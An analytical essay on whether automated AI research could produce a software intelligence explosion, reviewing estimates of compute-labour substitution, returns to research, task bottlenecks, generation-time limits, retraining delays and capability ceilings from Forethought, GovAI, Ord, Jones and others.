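Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from how AI companies divided their spending between people and chips. Their data run to 2024 and start in 2014 for DeepMind, 2016 for OpenAI, 2022 for Anthropic and 2023 for the Chinese company DeepSeek. This gives only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Headcounts come from the business database PitchBook and chip prices from cloud rental rates. For wages, they used DeepMind's and OpenAI's financial statements where they could, and filled the gaps from job advertisements and salary websites.

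The raw-compute version estimates σ directly from its definition. Chips have become far cheaper relative to wages. If they became ten times cheaper, companies would use about three times as much research compute per employee if σ were 0.5, and 380 times as much if σ were 2.58. Companies raised compute per employee so much that the estimate was 2.58, which makes research compute and labor strong substitutes.

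The other version assumes that researchers need experiments close in size to the company's largest training runs. The number of such experiments a company can run is proportional to its research compute divided by its training compute. Training runs have grown so quickly that each experiment has become more expensive relative to wages, even though chips have become cheaper. Companies kept paying for larger experiments, which suggests that people cannot replace them. The estimated σ is −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

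Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates in several ways.

| Data or method | Raw compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 only | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |
| Using local wages to correct for other causes | 2.77 | 0.13 |

They describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but the 0.89 estimate is on the other side of the threshold of 1. Taken literally, with equal weights for compute and labour, it implies that unlimited labour could raise effort to at most about 325 times its original level. Both this estimate and the one from 2020 onwards are within about one standard error of 1.

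Choosing between the two versions is hard because of how Whitfill and Wu measured research compute. They relied on one press report, which put OpenAI's 2024 spending on research compute at a third of its training spending, and applied that ratio to every company and year. This makes the number of near-frontier experiments constant in their data, and they warn that the version based on that number "could be badly wrong" if the ratio has changed.

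Whitfill and Wu argue that if the raw-compute version were right, adding training compute to the regression would not change σ, but it changes σ from 2.58 to −0.10. However, research compute is always a third of training compute in their data, so this check controls for part of the quantity the regression is meant to explain. Once training compute is held fixed, only staff numbers can vary, and the estimate reflects how hiring moved with relative prices. The near-frontier version explains 98% of the variation largely because the same series is on both sides of the equation.

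The raw-compute estimate may overstate how easily chips can replace people. Companies may have bought more compute because larger models worked better, while chips happened to be getting cheaper. The estimate also assumes that each company chose the cheapest mix of people and chips every year. The data are too weak to favour either answer, so σ remains unknown.

### Can researchers manage with smaller experiments?

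Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) discusses estimates from other industries, which range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI had used a figure of 0.7 for US manufacturing to argue that software-only acceleration would die out before efficiency had grown tenfold. With equal weights, that figure limits research to five or six times its present speed.

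Forethought replies that such estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by only about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. It adds that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around a new mix of inputs, and that AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise in days. Both replies are good reasons to distrust the 0.7 estimate, but the first is also a reason to distrust any other single estimate, including one more favourable to an intelligence explosion.

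The most important reply to the compute bottleneck argument is that research depends on how many experiments can be run, rather than on compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Because both inputs double, research effort also doubles whatever the elasticity of substitution between them (σ), and the bottleneck disappears even if they are perfect complements.

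A sceptic can answer that the useful experiments are the ones near the frontier. An efficiency gain makes those cheaper, but it also moves the frontier, because the company can train a more capable model for the same money. If experiments have to keep up with the frontier, the company can afford no more of them than before. Forethought replies that, by this reasoning, algorithmic progress should have slowed over the previous decade. Training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of possible near-frontier experiments fell significantly, yet algorithms kept improving without slowing down.

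This is strong evidence against the claim that research has a fixed need for near-frontier experiments. It is consistent with a weaker version of the claim, in which researchers learned to extrapolate from smaller and smaller tests. Whitfill and Wu include that skill as a constant in their model. If experiments at a thousandth of the frontier scale are informative, a company can run a thousand times as many with the same compute. A software explosion would require the skill to keep improving, but some flaws may show up only at full scale.

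Better researchers might also waste less compute by choosing more promising ideas, spotting bugs before a run begins and stopping failing experiments early. The formula above includes the number of researchers but not their skill. Forethought cites a survey by Eli Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every employee were as good as the best one instead of the median one. Their median guess was a sixfold speed-up. If they are right, that improvement alone would speed up progress more than unlimited ordinary labour could with σ at 0.7.

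Forethought finds a maximum speed-up of less than tenfold implausible and doubts that it would be below 30-fold. It therefore puts σ between about 0.83 and 1 and suggests that compute would not matter much until late in an explosion. Because this range for σ is inferred from a judgement about how fast research could go, it will not persuade someone who finds a low maximum believable. Compute could also matter from the start, because after the thousandfold jump in labour that automation might bring, effort is 32 times its old level if σ is 1 but only about ten times if σ is 0.83.

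Forethought's overall estimate is cautious, with a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold within a year on existing hardware.

A company can also move chips between running AI researchers and running experiments. Suppose it starts with equal numbers of chips for each, σ is 0.5 and labour is a hundred times its old level. Moving four-fifths of the researchers' chips to experiments raises effort from 2 to 3.3 times its original level, but the fixed total number of chips still limits how far it can rise. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) excludes experimental compute from its model and leaves the division of chips between these uses to future research.

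Cunningham and colleagues list two other possible bottlenecks, data and training compute, which affect how far better algorithms lead to more capable models. Forethought answers that an explosion does not require a growing supply of data, because software progress means getting the same capability from less compute and less data. That is true by definition, but forecasters extrapolate from past efficiency gains, some of which may have come from better data.

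### The penalty on the returns ratio

A simpler correction assumes that σ is 1 and multiplies r by labour's weight, 1 − γ. An example calculation from an internet forum discussion gives compute a weight (γ) of 0.4. It assumes that software efficiency grows 3.5-fold a year, research compute fourfold and labour 1.6-fold, which correspond to continuous growth rates of 1.25, 1.39 and 0.47.

combined input growth = 0.4 × 1.39 + 0.6 × 0.47 = 0.84

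r = 1.25/0.84 = 1.5

r with compute fixed = 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9

On these numbers, growth would accelerate if compute and labour both rose with efficiency, but not if only labour did. Small changes to the inputs reverse this conclusion.

| Assumption changed | r | r after the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Efficiency grows fourfold a year | 1.66 | 0.99 |
| Compute has a weight of 0.3 | 1.68 | 1.18 |
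| Compute has a weight of 0.5 | 1.35 | 0.67 |
| Compute has a weight of two-thirds | 1.16 | 0.39 |
| Doubling efficiency quadruples AI labour | 1.50 | 1.80 |

A higher weight on compute both lowers r and increases the penalty for holding compute fixed. The last row is based on a reply in the same discussion. If better algorithms make AI researchers more capable as well as cheaper, labour could rise with the square of training efficiency. That assumption alone doubles the result, and nobody has measured the effect.

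Ho and Whitfill, in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, give compute a weight of two-thirds. In a competitive market, an input's weight should equal its share of spending, and they guess that compute accounts for 59% to 75% of research spending. The resulting penalty divides every estimate of r by three, which lowers their central estimates from between 1.2 and 1.9 to between 0.4 and 0.6.

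If efficiency gains reduce the compute each experiment needs, they did so in the past too, and researchers could run more experiments than the raw growth in compute suggests. In the forum calculation, counting this lowers r from 1.5 to 0.94. The penalty then disappears, but the result is still slightly below 1. With σ at 1 and historical data used this way, whether experiments come to need less compute cannot change which side of the threshold the result falls on. It matters much more when the inputs are complements, because a fixed number of experiments would then limit research effort.

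### Feedback through the rest of the economy

All of these calculations keep the stock of chips fixed, which is reasonable over months but not over several years. In *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that the world's stock of AI compute has doubled every seven months since 2022. Steady growth in compute makes progress faster without making it accelerate. Compute can contribute to an explosion only if AI speeds up the growth of compute itself.

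*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) describes two channels through which AI can speed up its own progress. In the technological channel, better AI software helps people design better chips, and those chips run more AI researchers, which improve both the software and the chips. In the economic channel, AI raises output, and companies can spend part of the extra output on research and more chips. In the model, growth becomes explosive if the two channels together outweigh diminishing returns in each field.

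Suppose, in a simplified example with two sectors, that a 1% improvement in software leads to a further 0.6% improvement in software, and that the same holds for chips. Each feedback loop would fade on its own. But if a 1% improvement in either one also leads to a 0.5% improvement in the other, then a 1% improvement in both leads to a further 1.1% improvement in each, and the feedback sustains itself. An estimate of r for software alone would leave out this interaction between software and chips.

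In the full model, Davidson and colleagues need only three kinds of information to tell whether growth is explosive: labour's current share of income, the strength of diminishing returns in each technology sector, and the share of tasks that AI has automated in each sector. If AI automates the same share of tasks in every sector, the threshold for explosive growth is 13%. The effects of automation get larger near the threshold, so automating 8% of tasks is enough to double the long-run growth rate. Automating a task in hardware research does about ten times as much to bring on explosive growth as automating one in the production of final goods, because returns to hardware research have diminished slowly.

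If the feedback is only just strong enough to cross the threshold, economic output could take many decades to diverge. The most striking simulation is calibrated to recent trends in AI progress and starts from the assumption that AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the tasks in every other sector. Economic output then becomes infinite within six years.

The low thresholds depend on a Cobb-Douglas assumption about tasks, which Davidson and colleagues state explicitly. If AI does 5% of the tasks in a sector and its input rises a thousandfold, output rises by a factor of 1000^0.05, or about 41%. A millionfold rise roughly doubles output. Under this assumption, tasks that only people can do never stop growth, however much AI's input outgrows theirs.

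### Tasks that only people can do

The economist Charles Jones, whose equation most of these models use, thinks tasks are much harder to substitute for each other. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.3. Each task is then a weak link, so total output stays finite even if the output of every other task is infinite. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers can do very quickly, though people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

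In the simplest version, where people are equally good at every task, suppose machines do their tasks instantly and for free, and people concentrate on the remaining share m. Output compared with a world in which people do everything is then:

(1/m)^(1/(1 − σ))

| Share of tasks left to people | Maximum output with σ = 0.3 |
|---|---|
| 95% | 1.08 times |
| 50% | 2.7 times |
| 10% | 27 times |
| 1% | 720 times |

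Automating 5% of the work lets output grow without limit in a Cobb-Douglas model, but in this model it adds at most 8%. As with sequential projects, most of the gain comes as automation nears completion.

Jones and Tonetti base their figure of 0.3 on studies of how easily capital replaces labour. One review of many such studies found an average of 0.3, and other recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these estimates as upper limits because they include the effect of companies switching tasks from people to machines. They also note that computers' share of US business income fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%, even though computing power grew enormously. When weak links limit output, each additional unit of computing is worth less as computing becomes more abundant.

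In 2019, Aghion, Jones and Jones emphasised that such bottlenecks could restrain growth, but found that explosive growth was possible if AI fully automated the production of both goods and ideas. Jones and Tonetti add a feedback loop in which automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. In one of their simulations, AI continues the pattern of automation in US business since 1950, and economic growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In another, the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, and income becomes infinite, but not until around 2060, when machines take over the last weak links. Their paper is preliminary and its numbers may change.

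Davidson and colleagues accept that such bottlenecks are important but reply that growth can still explode if AI takes over new tasks fast enough. The formula for weak links supports them. If the share of tasks left to people falls by 2% a year, maximum output rises by only 2.9% a year, but if the share halves each year, maximum output rises 2.7-fold each year. The two groups therefore disagree mainly about how fast the human share will shrink, and Jones and Tonetti base their answer on a historical record in which machines took decades to spread.

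For AI research, *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* makes that speed an explicit quantity, μ (mu). When the level of technology rises by 1%, the share of research tasks that only people can do shrinks by μ per cent. With tasks as complements and AI cheap enough not to be the bottleneck itself, research effort rises by μ/(1 − σ) per cent. Growth then accelerates if:

r × μ/(1 − σ) > 1

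If σ is 0.3 and r is 1.39, which is GovAI's estimate before any compute penalty, μ has to exceed 0.5. This means each doubling of A would have to remove more than about 30% of the tasks still left to people. Growth could then accelerate well before full automation.

Nobody has measured μ. The share of Anthropic's research tasks that people still lead fell from about 99% to 74% between February and August 2026. That is a fall of 31% per doubling of software efficiency if efficiency was tripling every year, or 20% if it was doubling every 4.5 months. These figures are close to the requirement, but task counts are a poor measure, and AI presumably took over the easiest tasks first.

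Economy-wide evidence is also a poor guide to σ and μ inside an AI company. Much work in the wider economy is physical, and automating it requires building and installing machines. Most AI research happens on computers, where a new model can automate a task the day it is released. Software could therefore improve explosively for a time while economic growth stayed close to Jones and Tonetti's 2.5%.

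## The time each round of improvement takes

A new model may automate research tasks on the day a company releases it, but the company first has to train it. A differential equation such as dA/dt = kA^p leaves out this training time, so every gain immediately speeds up the search for the next one. In GovAI's calculation, the third doubling of software efficiency and every later one each take less time than the roughly three months needed to train a leading model in early 2025.

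Ignoring the delay is harmless when it is short enough. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from a loudspeaker. The sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel back, so the volume of the feedback rises in steps, but the steps are so brief that people often don't hear them. In AI research the steps can last months or years. Ord therefore replaces the differential equation with a difference equation, in which A changes once per round:

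A after the next round = A now + f(A now)

Here f(A) is the gain from one round, and the generation time is how long a round takes. Ord borrows the term "generation time" from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions.

### Squaring A and adding 1

If every round takes three months and squares A, which starts at 2, then A is 4 after three months, 16 after six, 256 after nine and 65,536 after a year. After two years it is about 10⁷⁷. A is still finite at every date, because only a finite number of rounds fit in before then and each one turns a finite number into another finite number. In the differential equation with the same f(A), which is A² − A per three months, A diverges after about two months, before the first round would have finished.

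Now suppose each round adds only 1 to A, but takes half as long as the one before, like the doublings in Yudkowsky's schedule for computer chips. If the first round takes three months, A goes from 2 to 3 after 3 months, to 4 after 4.5 months and to 5 after 5.25 months. All the rounds together take six months, so A passes every finite level before then and growth is singular.

In the singular case, A stays low for almost the whole six months. It reaches 12 with about four hours left and 32 with 15 milliseconds left. If every round took at least a day, A would be only 10 after six months and would then rise by 1 a day.

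### Ord's theorem

Ord proves that in a model made of rounds, growth is singular if and only if two conditions hold:

1. The times of all the rounds add up to a finite total.
2. The gains from all the rounds add up to more than any finite number.

If the first condition fails, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so A is still finite on that date. If the second condition fails, A never exceeds some fixed level, however many rounds finish. If both hold, infinitely many rounds finish by a fixed date, and A passes every level by then.

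Meeting one condition by a wide margin doesn't make up for failing the other. If the nth round takes 1/n months, the total time is infinite, so growth is not singular even if every round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 months, the total time is about 101 months, and growth is singular even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

Nobody could tell those two schedules apart by timing the rounds, because the first million take 14.4 months on one and 13.5 months on the other. The theorem is exact, but it has the same practical weakness as the integral test for differential equations, since both depend on what happens infinitely far along.

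Whether rounds can become arbitrarily short affects which kind of growth to expect. Superexponential growth without a singularity is unusual in differential equations, but when rounds have a fixed length, superexponential growth never produces a singularity. Ord thinks it very unlikely that rounds could become arbitrarily short, so he treats superexponential growth without a singularity as the default.

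### Generation time and doubling time

A round that takes one second and doubles A has the same doubling time as a round that takes two seconds and quadruples it. Doubling time therefore depends on both how long a round takes (the generation time) and how much it increases A, so it can shrink towards zero while generation time stays the same.

This happens when A is squared every three months. The first round contains one doubling, the second two, the third four and the fourth eight, so the average doubling time falls from 3 months to 1.5, 0.75 and 0.375. Each round still takes three months, so A does not reach a singularity at month 6. Continuing the series of doubling times and adding it up would wrongly predict one, because the sum includes only one doubling from each round.

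Ord concludes that only generation time can set the threshold for singular growth. This is slightly too strong, since adding up the time for every doubling also gives the right answer. But generation time is more useful to track, because physical processes such as training a model limit it directly.

### A fixed delay in the standard model

Li and colleagues add a delay to Jones's equation, the one behind most current models. In their version, research continues all the time, but a discovery enlarges the AI workforce only after a deployment time D:

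dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (kA(t − D))^λ

A(t − D) is the level that A had reached a time D earlier. The difficulty of finding new ideas still depends on the current level, A(t). If B stands for A^β, the equation becomes much simpler:

dB/dt = C × B(t − D)^r

C is a constant. If D is three months, the right-hand side over the next three months depends only on values that B has already taken. Those values are finite, so B can rise only by a finite amount. The same argument applies to each later three-month period. Any fixed delay, however short, therefore prevents B from becoming infinite in finite time, however large r is.

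When r is above 1, growth is eventually double-exponential, and log A grows by a factor of about r in every period of length D. With a delay of three months and GovAI's r of 1.39, log A doubles about every 6.4 months in the long run. At that pace, a thousandfold gain becomes a millionfold gain after about six months and a trillionfold gain after about a year.

The delay also slows growth long before the date of divergence. The table uses GovAI's λ of 1.40 and β of 1.01. In both columns, A initially grows at a rate equivalent to doubling every 4.5 months, and the second column assumes that it had grown at that rate for the previous three months.

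| | No delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| Time for A to grow 370-fold | 15 months | 22 months |
| Growth rate by then, compared with the start | 10 times | 3 times |
| Growth in A by month 16.7 | infinite | about 50-fold |

A three-month delay is short compared with the 15 months that the first 370-fold gain takes without one. But the delay keeps the workforce three months out of date, which slows progress more as growth speeds up.

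The proof requires all of the feedback to go through the delay, so it does not cover a system in which some improvements, such as better tools, help the AI researchers immediately. It also does not cover a delay that keeps shrinking. Ord notes that a delayed equation can still diverge if the delay falls to zero quickly enough.

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives the same speed limit in a different way. In his model, a small extra gain in capability, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows over successive development cycles if a reproduction number, R, is above 1. R is the strength of the feedback relative to the rate at which progress gets harder. The cycle duration, τ (tau), is the full time from an improvement in capability to the resulting increase in research productivity.

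However fast the research is, the extra gain can't grow faster than R-fold per cycle. If R is 2 and a cycle takes half a year, the limit is fourfold a year. With these values, if rising difficulty alone would cut research productivity by 63% a year, the extra gain grows 1.7-fold a year. Making all research ten times as fast raises this to 3.2-fold, and making it a hundred times as fast raises it only to 3.9-fold. Beyond some point, a company that adds chips or researchers gains very little from this feedback unless it also shortens the cycle.

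### How long rounds take now

Burtsev assumes that each cycle takes half a year. He calls this figure plausible, uses values from 0.3 to 1 year in other scenarios, and lists cycle duration among the quantities that researchers still need to measure.

The time each round takes will probably vary, because AI can improve AI in several ways. Ord gives rough orders of magnitude. Designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the most advanced chips, would take decades. Improving pretraining, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, takes months. Improving a scaffold, meaning the prompts, tools and programs around a model, can take seconds.

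Pretraining has the best published figures. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, leaked data suggest that OpenAI trained GPT-4 for 90 to 100 days on around 25,000 chips. Epoch AI estimates that the training time of frontier language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects runs to reach nine months around 2027, with a 90% range of 2025 to 2029, and calculates that longer runs would not make economic sense. If runs reach nine months in 2027 at that growth rate, a run in 2025 would have taken four or five months.

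The training part of each round has therefore been getting longer, while singular growth would require it to shrink towards zero. But this trend is weak evidence about what would happen in an explosion, because companies choose how long to train. Forethought points out that if progress were very fast, a model could be out of date before a long training run finished, so companies would have a strong reason to prefer shorter runs.

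A round also includes more than the final training run. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, describe that run as the last step of a long process in which companies run experiments at various scales, generate synthetic data and train models they never release. Epoch AI notes that weeks or months often pass between the end of training and a model's announcement. This delay may matter less for the feedback, since a company's researchers can start using a model before it is announced.

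Reinforcement learning usually happens during fine-tuning, the phase after pretraining. In early 2025, Forethought described fine-tuning as much shorter than pretraining but becoming longer and more important for capabilities. Ord suggests that governments or the industry could require frontier companies to report their current generation times, especially for pretraining and reinforcement learning. This would be an easy way to replace some of the guesses about these times.

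The quickest rounds are also the most likely to run out of improvements. An agent could redesign its own scaffold thousands of times in a day, but Ord thinks the gains would soon level off if the underlying model stayed the same. That process could meet the first condition of his theorem, that rounds shrink towards zero, but fail the second, that gains are unlimited. New chips and new pretraining runs leave more room for improvement, but each round takes a long time. Singular growth requires a feedback process, or a combination of several, that meets both conditions.

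### Whether retraining blocks an explosion

Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson, concludes that retraining would slow the acceleration without stopping it. Davidson's best guess is that, under full automation and ignoring retraining, software efficiency has to double about five times before the pace of software progress doubles. If companies have to retrain, they must also halve the training time for the pace to double. This takes one more doubling of efficiency, which they use to train an equally capable model with half the computation instead of a better model with the same amount. The pace then doubles after every six doublings of efficiency instead of five, so acceleration takes about 20% longer.

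The extra doubling matters more when the feedback is strong. If one doubling would have been enough to double the pace, retraining raises the number to two. GovAI's central values are between these cases and imply that the pace doubles after about 2.6 doublings, or 3.6 with retraining. If the first doubling still takes 4.5 months, divergence moves from 19 months to 25.

Davidson also built a spreadsheet model in which full automation arrives suddenly and a training run still takes 100 days. At first, efficiency doubles roughly every month. The table shows how many months pass before A diverges.

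| Doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First run takes 100 days | First run takes 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 | 27 | 16 |
| 3 | 5 | 16 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 1.3 | 4.6 | 3.2 |

In the spreadsheet, retraining makes the explosion take two to three and a half times as long, compared with 1.2 times in the simpler calculation. The effect is larger because automation arrives suddenly in the spreadsheet, before companies have time to shorten their training runs. The simpler calculation assumes that they shorten them gradually as progress speeds up, so the runs are already short when full automation arrives. Forethought considers an explosion that finishes within ten months unlikely if runs still take three months at the start.

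Even the spreadsheet may overestimate the speed of progress. It assumes that training continues without a break and adds to the benefits of earlier training, so companies never have to train a model from scratch. Better algorithms immediately make each further day of training more effective. The model can still diverge because improvements never have to wait out a fixed period. But it also leaves out improvements that need no retraining, such as better tools and cheaper ways to run a model, and these could allow faster progress.

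The more important assumption is that training times can keep falling. Forethought's longer paper on AI research automation gives an example in which a company uses a 30-fold gain in efficiency to cut two-month training runs to a third of their length, while still training a model with ten times as much effective computation. A company could do this several times, but doing it forever would require splitting each run across more and more chips or shrinking the computation towards nothing. Davidson acknowledges that retraining could slow an explosion much more if companies can't spread the work widely enough. His result is persuasive for the first few halvings, which are enough for a large speed-up, but it does not show that growth would be singular.

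### When rounds stop getting shorter

Ord expects each kind of round to have some minimum length, and describes the four phases of growth that would follow. At first, people do the research and A grows exponentially. As AI takes over the research, rounds get shorter and the growth rate rises, so growth is superexponential. Once rounds reach their minimum length, growth is exponential again, but much faster. Finally, A levels off as it approaches a ceiling.

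Suppose each round raises A by 50%. The first round takes 12 months and each later one takes 30% less time than the one before. With no minimum length, infinitely many rounds would fit into 40 months, and A would become infinite. If no round can take less than a month, rounds shrink to that length after about 37 months, when A is 17 times its starting value. By month 40, A is 58 times its starting value, and it then grows 130-fold a year, compared with 1.5-fold in the first year.

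The minimum length makes an enormous difference to the final speed.

| Shortest possible round | Growth per year at 50% a round |
|---|---|
| 3 months | 5-fold |
| 1 month | 130-fold |
| 1 week | 1.4 billion-fold |

Growth in the first row is not much faster than the threefold yearly growth in training efficiency that Cunningham and colleagues assume for today. Growth in the last row would be an extreme intelligence explosion by any ordinary standard, though it has no singularity and is not superexponential once rounds reach their minimum length. A minimum generation time therefore rules out an explosion in the strongest sense, but how much it limits compressed progress depends on how long the minimum is.

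These phases also depend on the gain per round. If every round added the same amount to A instead of the same percentage, growth would become linear once rounds stopped getting shorter. If the percentage gain kept rising, growth could remain superexponential even with every round taking three months, as it does when each round squares A.

Longer rounds could increase the gain from each round, because a large AI workforce can collect many improvements while it waits for the next training run. If a company's AI researchers found enough improvements in three months to make the next system ten times as capable, as measured by A, then A would grow 10,000-fold in a year with only four new systems. Ord warns that larger jumps between releases would remove the chance to learn from the harms that systems of intermediate power cause.

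## Ceilings, and how large a finite explosion could be

A tenfold gain every three months can continue only while there is something left to improve, so a low ceiling would keep the explosion small even if feedback were strong.

### How a ceiling changes the curve

The standard way to add a ceiling K to exponential growth is the logistic equation:

dA/dt = kA(1 − A/K)

While A is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. When A reaches half of K, the growth rate is half its original value, and at K growth stops. Suppose A starts at 1, doubles every year at first, and can't exceed 1,000. It reaches 10 after 3.3 years, just as it would without a ceiling. It reaches 100 after 6.8 years instead of 6.6, and 900 after 13.1 years instead of 9.8.

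The early part of the curve therefore contains almost no information about K. When A reaches 10, the growth rate is 99% of its original value if the ceiling is 1,000 and 99.999% if the ceiling is a million, a difference too small to detect in any realistic measurement of AI progress.

Ord makes the related point that a hyperbola will probably stop fitting at an earlier date than an exponential would, but not necessarily at a lower level of capability. In the earlier example with a growth exponent of 1.4, A reaches a thousand times its starting level after 4.7 years and a million times after 4.98. Raising the ceiling from a thousand to a million would therefore make the explosion far larger but only a few months longer. If A doubled every year instead, the same change would add ten years.

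The logistic equation also assumes that the ceiling barely slows growth until A gets close to it. Research could instead get steadily less productive from the start. If the returns ratio r falls by the same amount with every doubling of A and reaches zero at the ceiling of 1,000, r has halved by the time A is 32, after half the doublings from 1 to 1,000. The logistic growth rate at that point is still 97% of its original value.

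### What could set the ceiling

Physics sets the highest ceiling, but nobody can yet calculate a maximum for A from Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. Current chip technology sets a lower ceiling. Better chips could raise it, but slowly, since Ord roughly estimates that a successor to today's best lithography would take decades.

With the chips fixed, the remaining ceiling is on how much software can improve. For example, Forethought notes that no program will ever make a basic calculator think as well as a top human expert. Its August 2025 simulation, by Davidson and Houlden, includes a numerical estimate of how far away this ceiling is, using the human brain as a reference point.

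The estimate starts from a guess that the first AI system able to automate all AI research will take 10²⁸ calculations to train. A person's lifetime of learning takes roughly 10²⁴, so human learning would be about 10,000 times as efficient. Both figures are uncertain, and Davidson and Houlden use a range of 100 to a million for the ratio. The distance to the ceiling depends on the starting system, since one that took a hundred times as many calculations to train would begin a hundred times further from human efficiency.

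They then list ways in which learning could be more efficient than it is in people.

| Possible improvement on human learning | Low guess | High guess |
|---|---|---|
| Much more data for a brain of the same size | 10 times | 100,000 times |
| Only data relevant to the job | 3 | 10 |
| Better-quality data | 3 | 300 |
| No biological constraints on wiring and signalling | 3 | 100 |
| Combining the best of human genetic variation | 3 | 10 |
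| A better learning algorithm | 3 | 30 |
| Faster communication between copies | 3 | 10 |
| All of these multiplied together | 7,300 | 90 trillion |

The low guesses multiply to about four orders of magnitude (factors of ten) and the high guesses to about 14. Davidson and Houlden thought 14 was extremely high and might include some gains twice, so they cut it to ten. Adding the two to six orders of magnitude between the first system and human learning gives a total of 6 to 16.

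The first three rows concern data and the rest algorithms. At the high end, data accounts for more than eight of the 14 orders of magnitude, largely because of the first row. That row applies a rule of thumb for language models, about 20 words or word-parts of training text per adjustable parameter, to the brain's roughly 10¹⁴ connections. People take in only about a billion data points in 30 years if each second counts as one, so by this rule the brain has far too little data for its size. But a second of sight and sound is not much like a word, and the brain may follow a different rule, as Davidson and Houlden acknowledge.

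Human learning shows that the first few orders of magnitude of efficiency gains are probably possible, though perhaps not on today's chips. The rest of the range is much more speculative. The largest documented gain cited for training efficiency is about a hundredfold, for GPT-2 over three years. Even the low end of the range for remaining gains is 10,000 times larger than that.

### Compressed progress without acceleration

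An explosion in the weakest sense requires some room below the ceiling, but it does not require r to exceed 1. Suppose software efficiency used to double every year, and automation suddenly makes the next doubling take 1.5 months. In the next table, each later doubling takes either 1.2 times as long as the one before it or 0.76 times as long, the ratio given by GovAI's central values. In the last column, automation cuts the first doubling only to six months.

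| Doublings completed | 1.5 months, then each 1.2 times as long | 1.5 months, then each 0.76 times as long | 6 months, then each 0.76 times as long |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 months | 1.5 months | 6 months |
| 5 | 11 months | 4.7 months | 19 months |
| 7 | 19 months | 5.3 months | 21 months |
| 10 | 39 months | 5.8 months | 23 months |

In the first case, r is below 1 and progress slows from the start, but five years of progress at the old pace still takes only 11 months. Doublings again take longer than a year starting with the thirteenth, about five years after automation.

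With the smaller jump, growth accelerates to a mathematical singularity, but it stays behind the fading case for the first seven doublings. If the ceiling were a hundred times the starting level, fewer than seven doublings away, the fading case would reach it first. The accelerating case would reach the ceiling first only if the ceiling were higher.

### Davidson and Houlden's simulation

Davidson and Houlden's simulation combines a jump, feedback and a ceiling. It draws the inputs at random because nobody knows their values. The simulation starts when AI can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. Research labour therefore rises 900-fold, while compute stays fixed.

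The first input is how much this speeds up software progress. Davidson and Houlden collected several estimates.

| Method | Speed-up of software progress |
|---|---|
| Five researchers' guesses about the total effect | 10 times |
| The same researchers' guesses about separate sources, combined | 28 times |
| Interviews about working with a tenth of the compute | 21 times |
| *AI 2027*'s list of specific gains | 5 times for a somewhat weaker system, 417 times for a stronger one |
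| A formula that gives compute and labour equal weight | 15 times |

The formula counts extra researchers and extra speed separately. Having 30 times as many researchers makes research only 2.8 times as fast, because they get in each other's way. Having researchers who think 30 times as fast makes it 5.5 times as fast, and the two together make it 15 times as fast. Davidson and Houlden chose a lower range, 2 to 32 with a median of 8, partly because weaker AI systems will already have found some of the easy improvements.

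The next input is r, which in this model already includes the penalty for fixed compute. Its median comes from one published estimate and five adjustments.

| Step | r after this step |
|---|---|
| Published estimate for computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes the AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Improvements made after training count too | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
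| Researchers can no longer move to larger hardware and find new easy gains there | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before full automation arrives | 1.2 |

The doubling in the second row is a compromise between small machine-learning experiments, which suggested a factor of 1.7, and studies of human productivity, which suggested 2.5. With 1.7 and the other steps unchanged, the final value is about 1.0, right at the threshold. Davidson and Houlden use a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and sample it evenly on a logarithmic scale, which puts 58% of the draws above 1. Their conclusion that progress has about a 60% chance of accelerating after the initial jump therefore follows directly from the range they chose.

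The simulation then proceeds one doubling at a time:

1. It divides the recent doubling time of software, which Davidson and Houlden put at three months, by the initial speed-up. With a speed-up of 8, the first doubling takes 11 days.
2. It multiplies the doubling time by 2^(λ(1/r − 1)) to get the length of the next doubling.
3. It subtracts a fixed amount from r, chosen so that r reaches zero at the ceiling, and repeats the process.

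The three-month doubling time is an adjusted figure. Training efficiency doubled every eight or nine months. Davidson and Houlden shortened this to six months to include improvements made after training, then halved it to three because they measure software by the number of extra AI researchers that would be equally useful.

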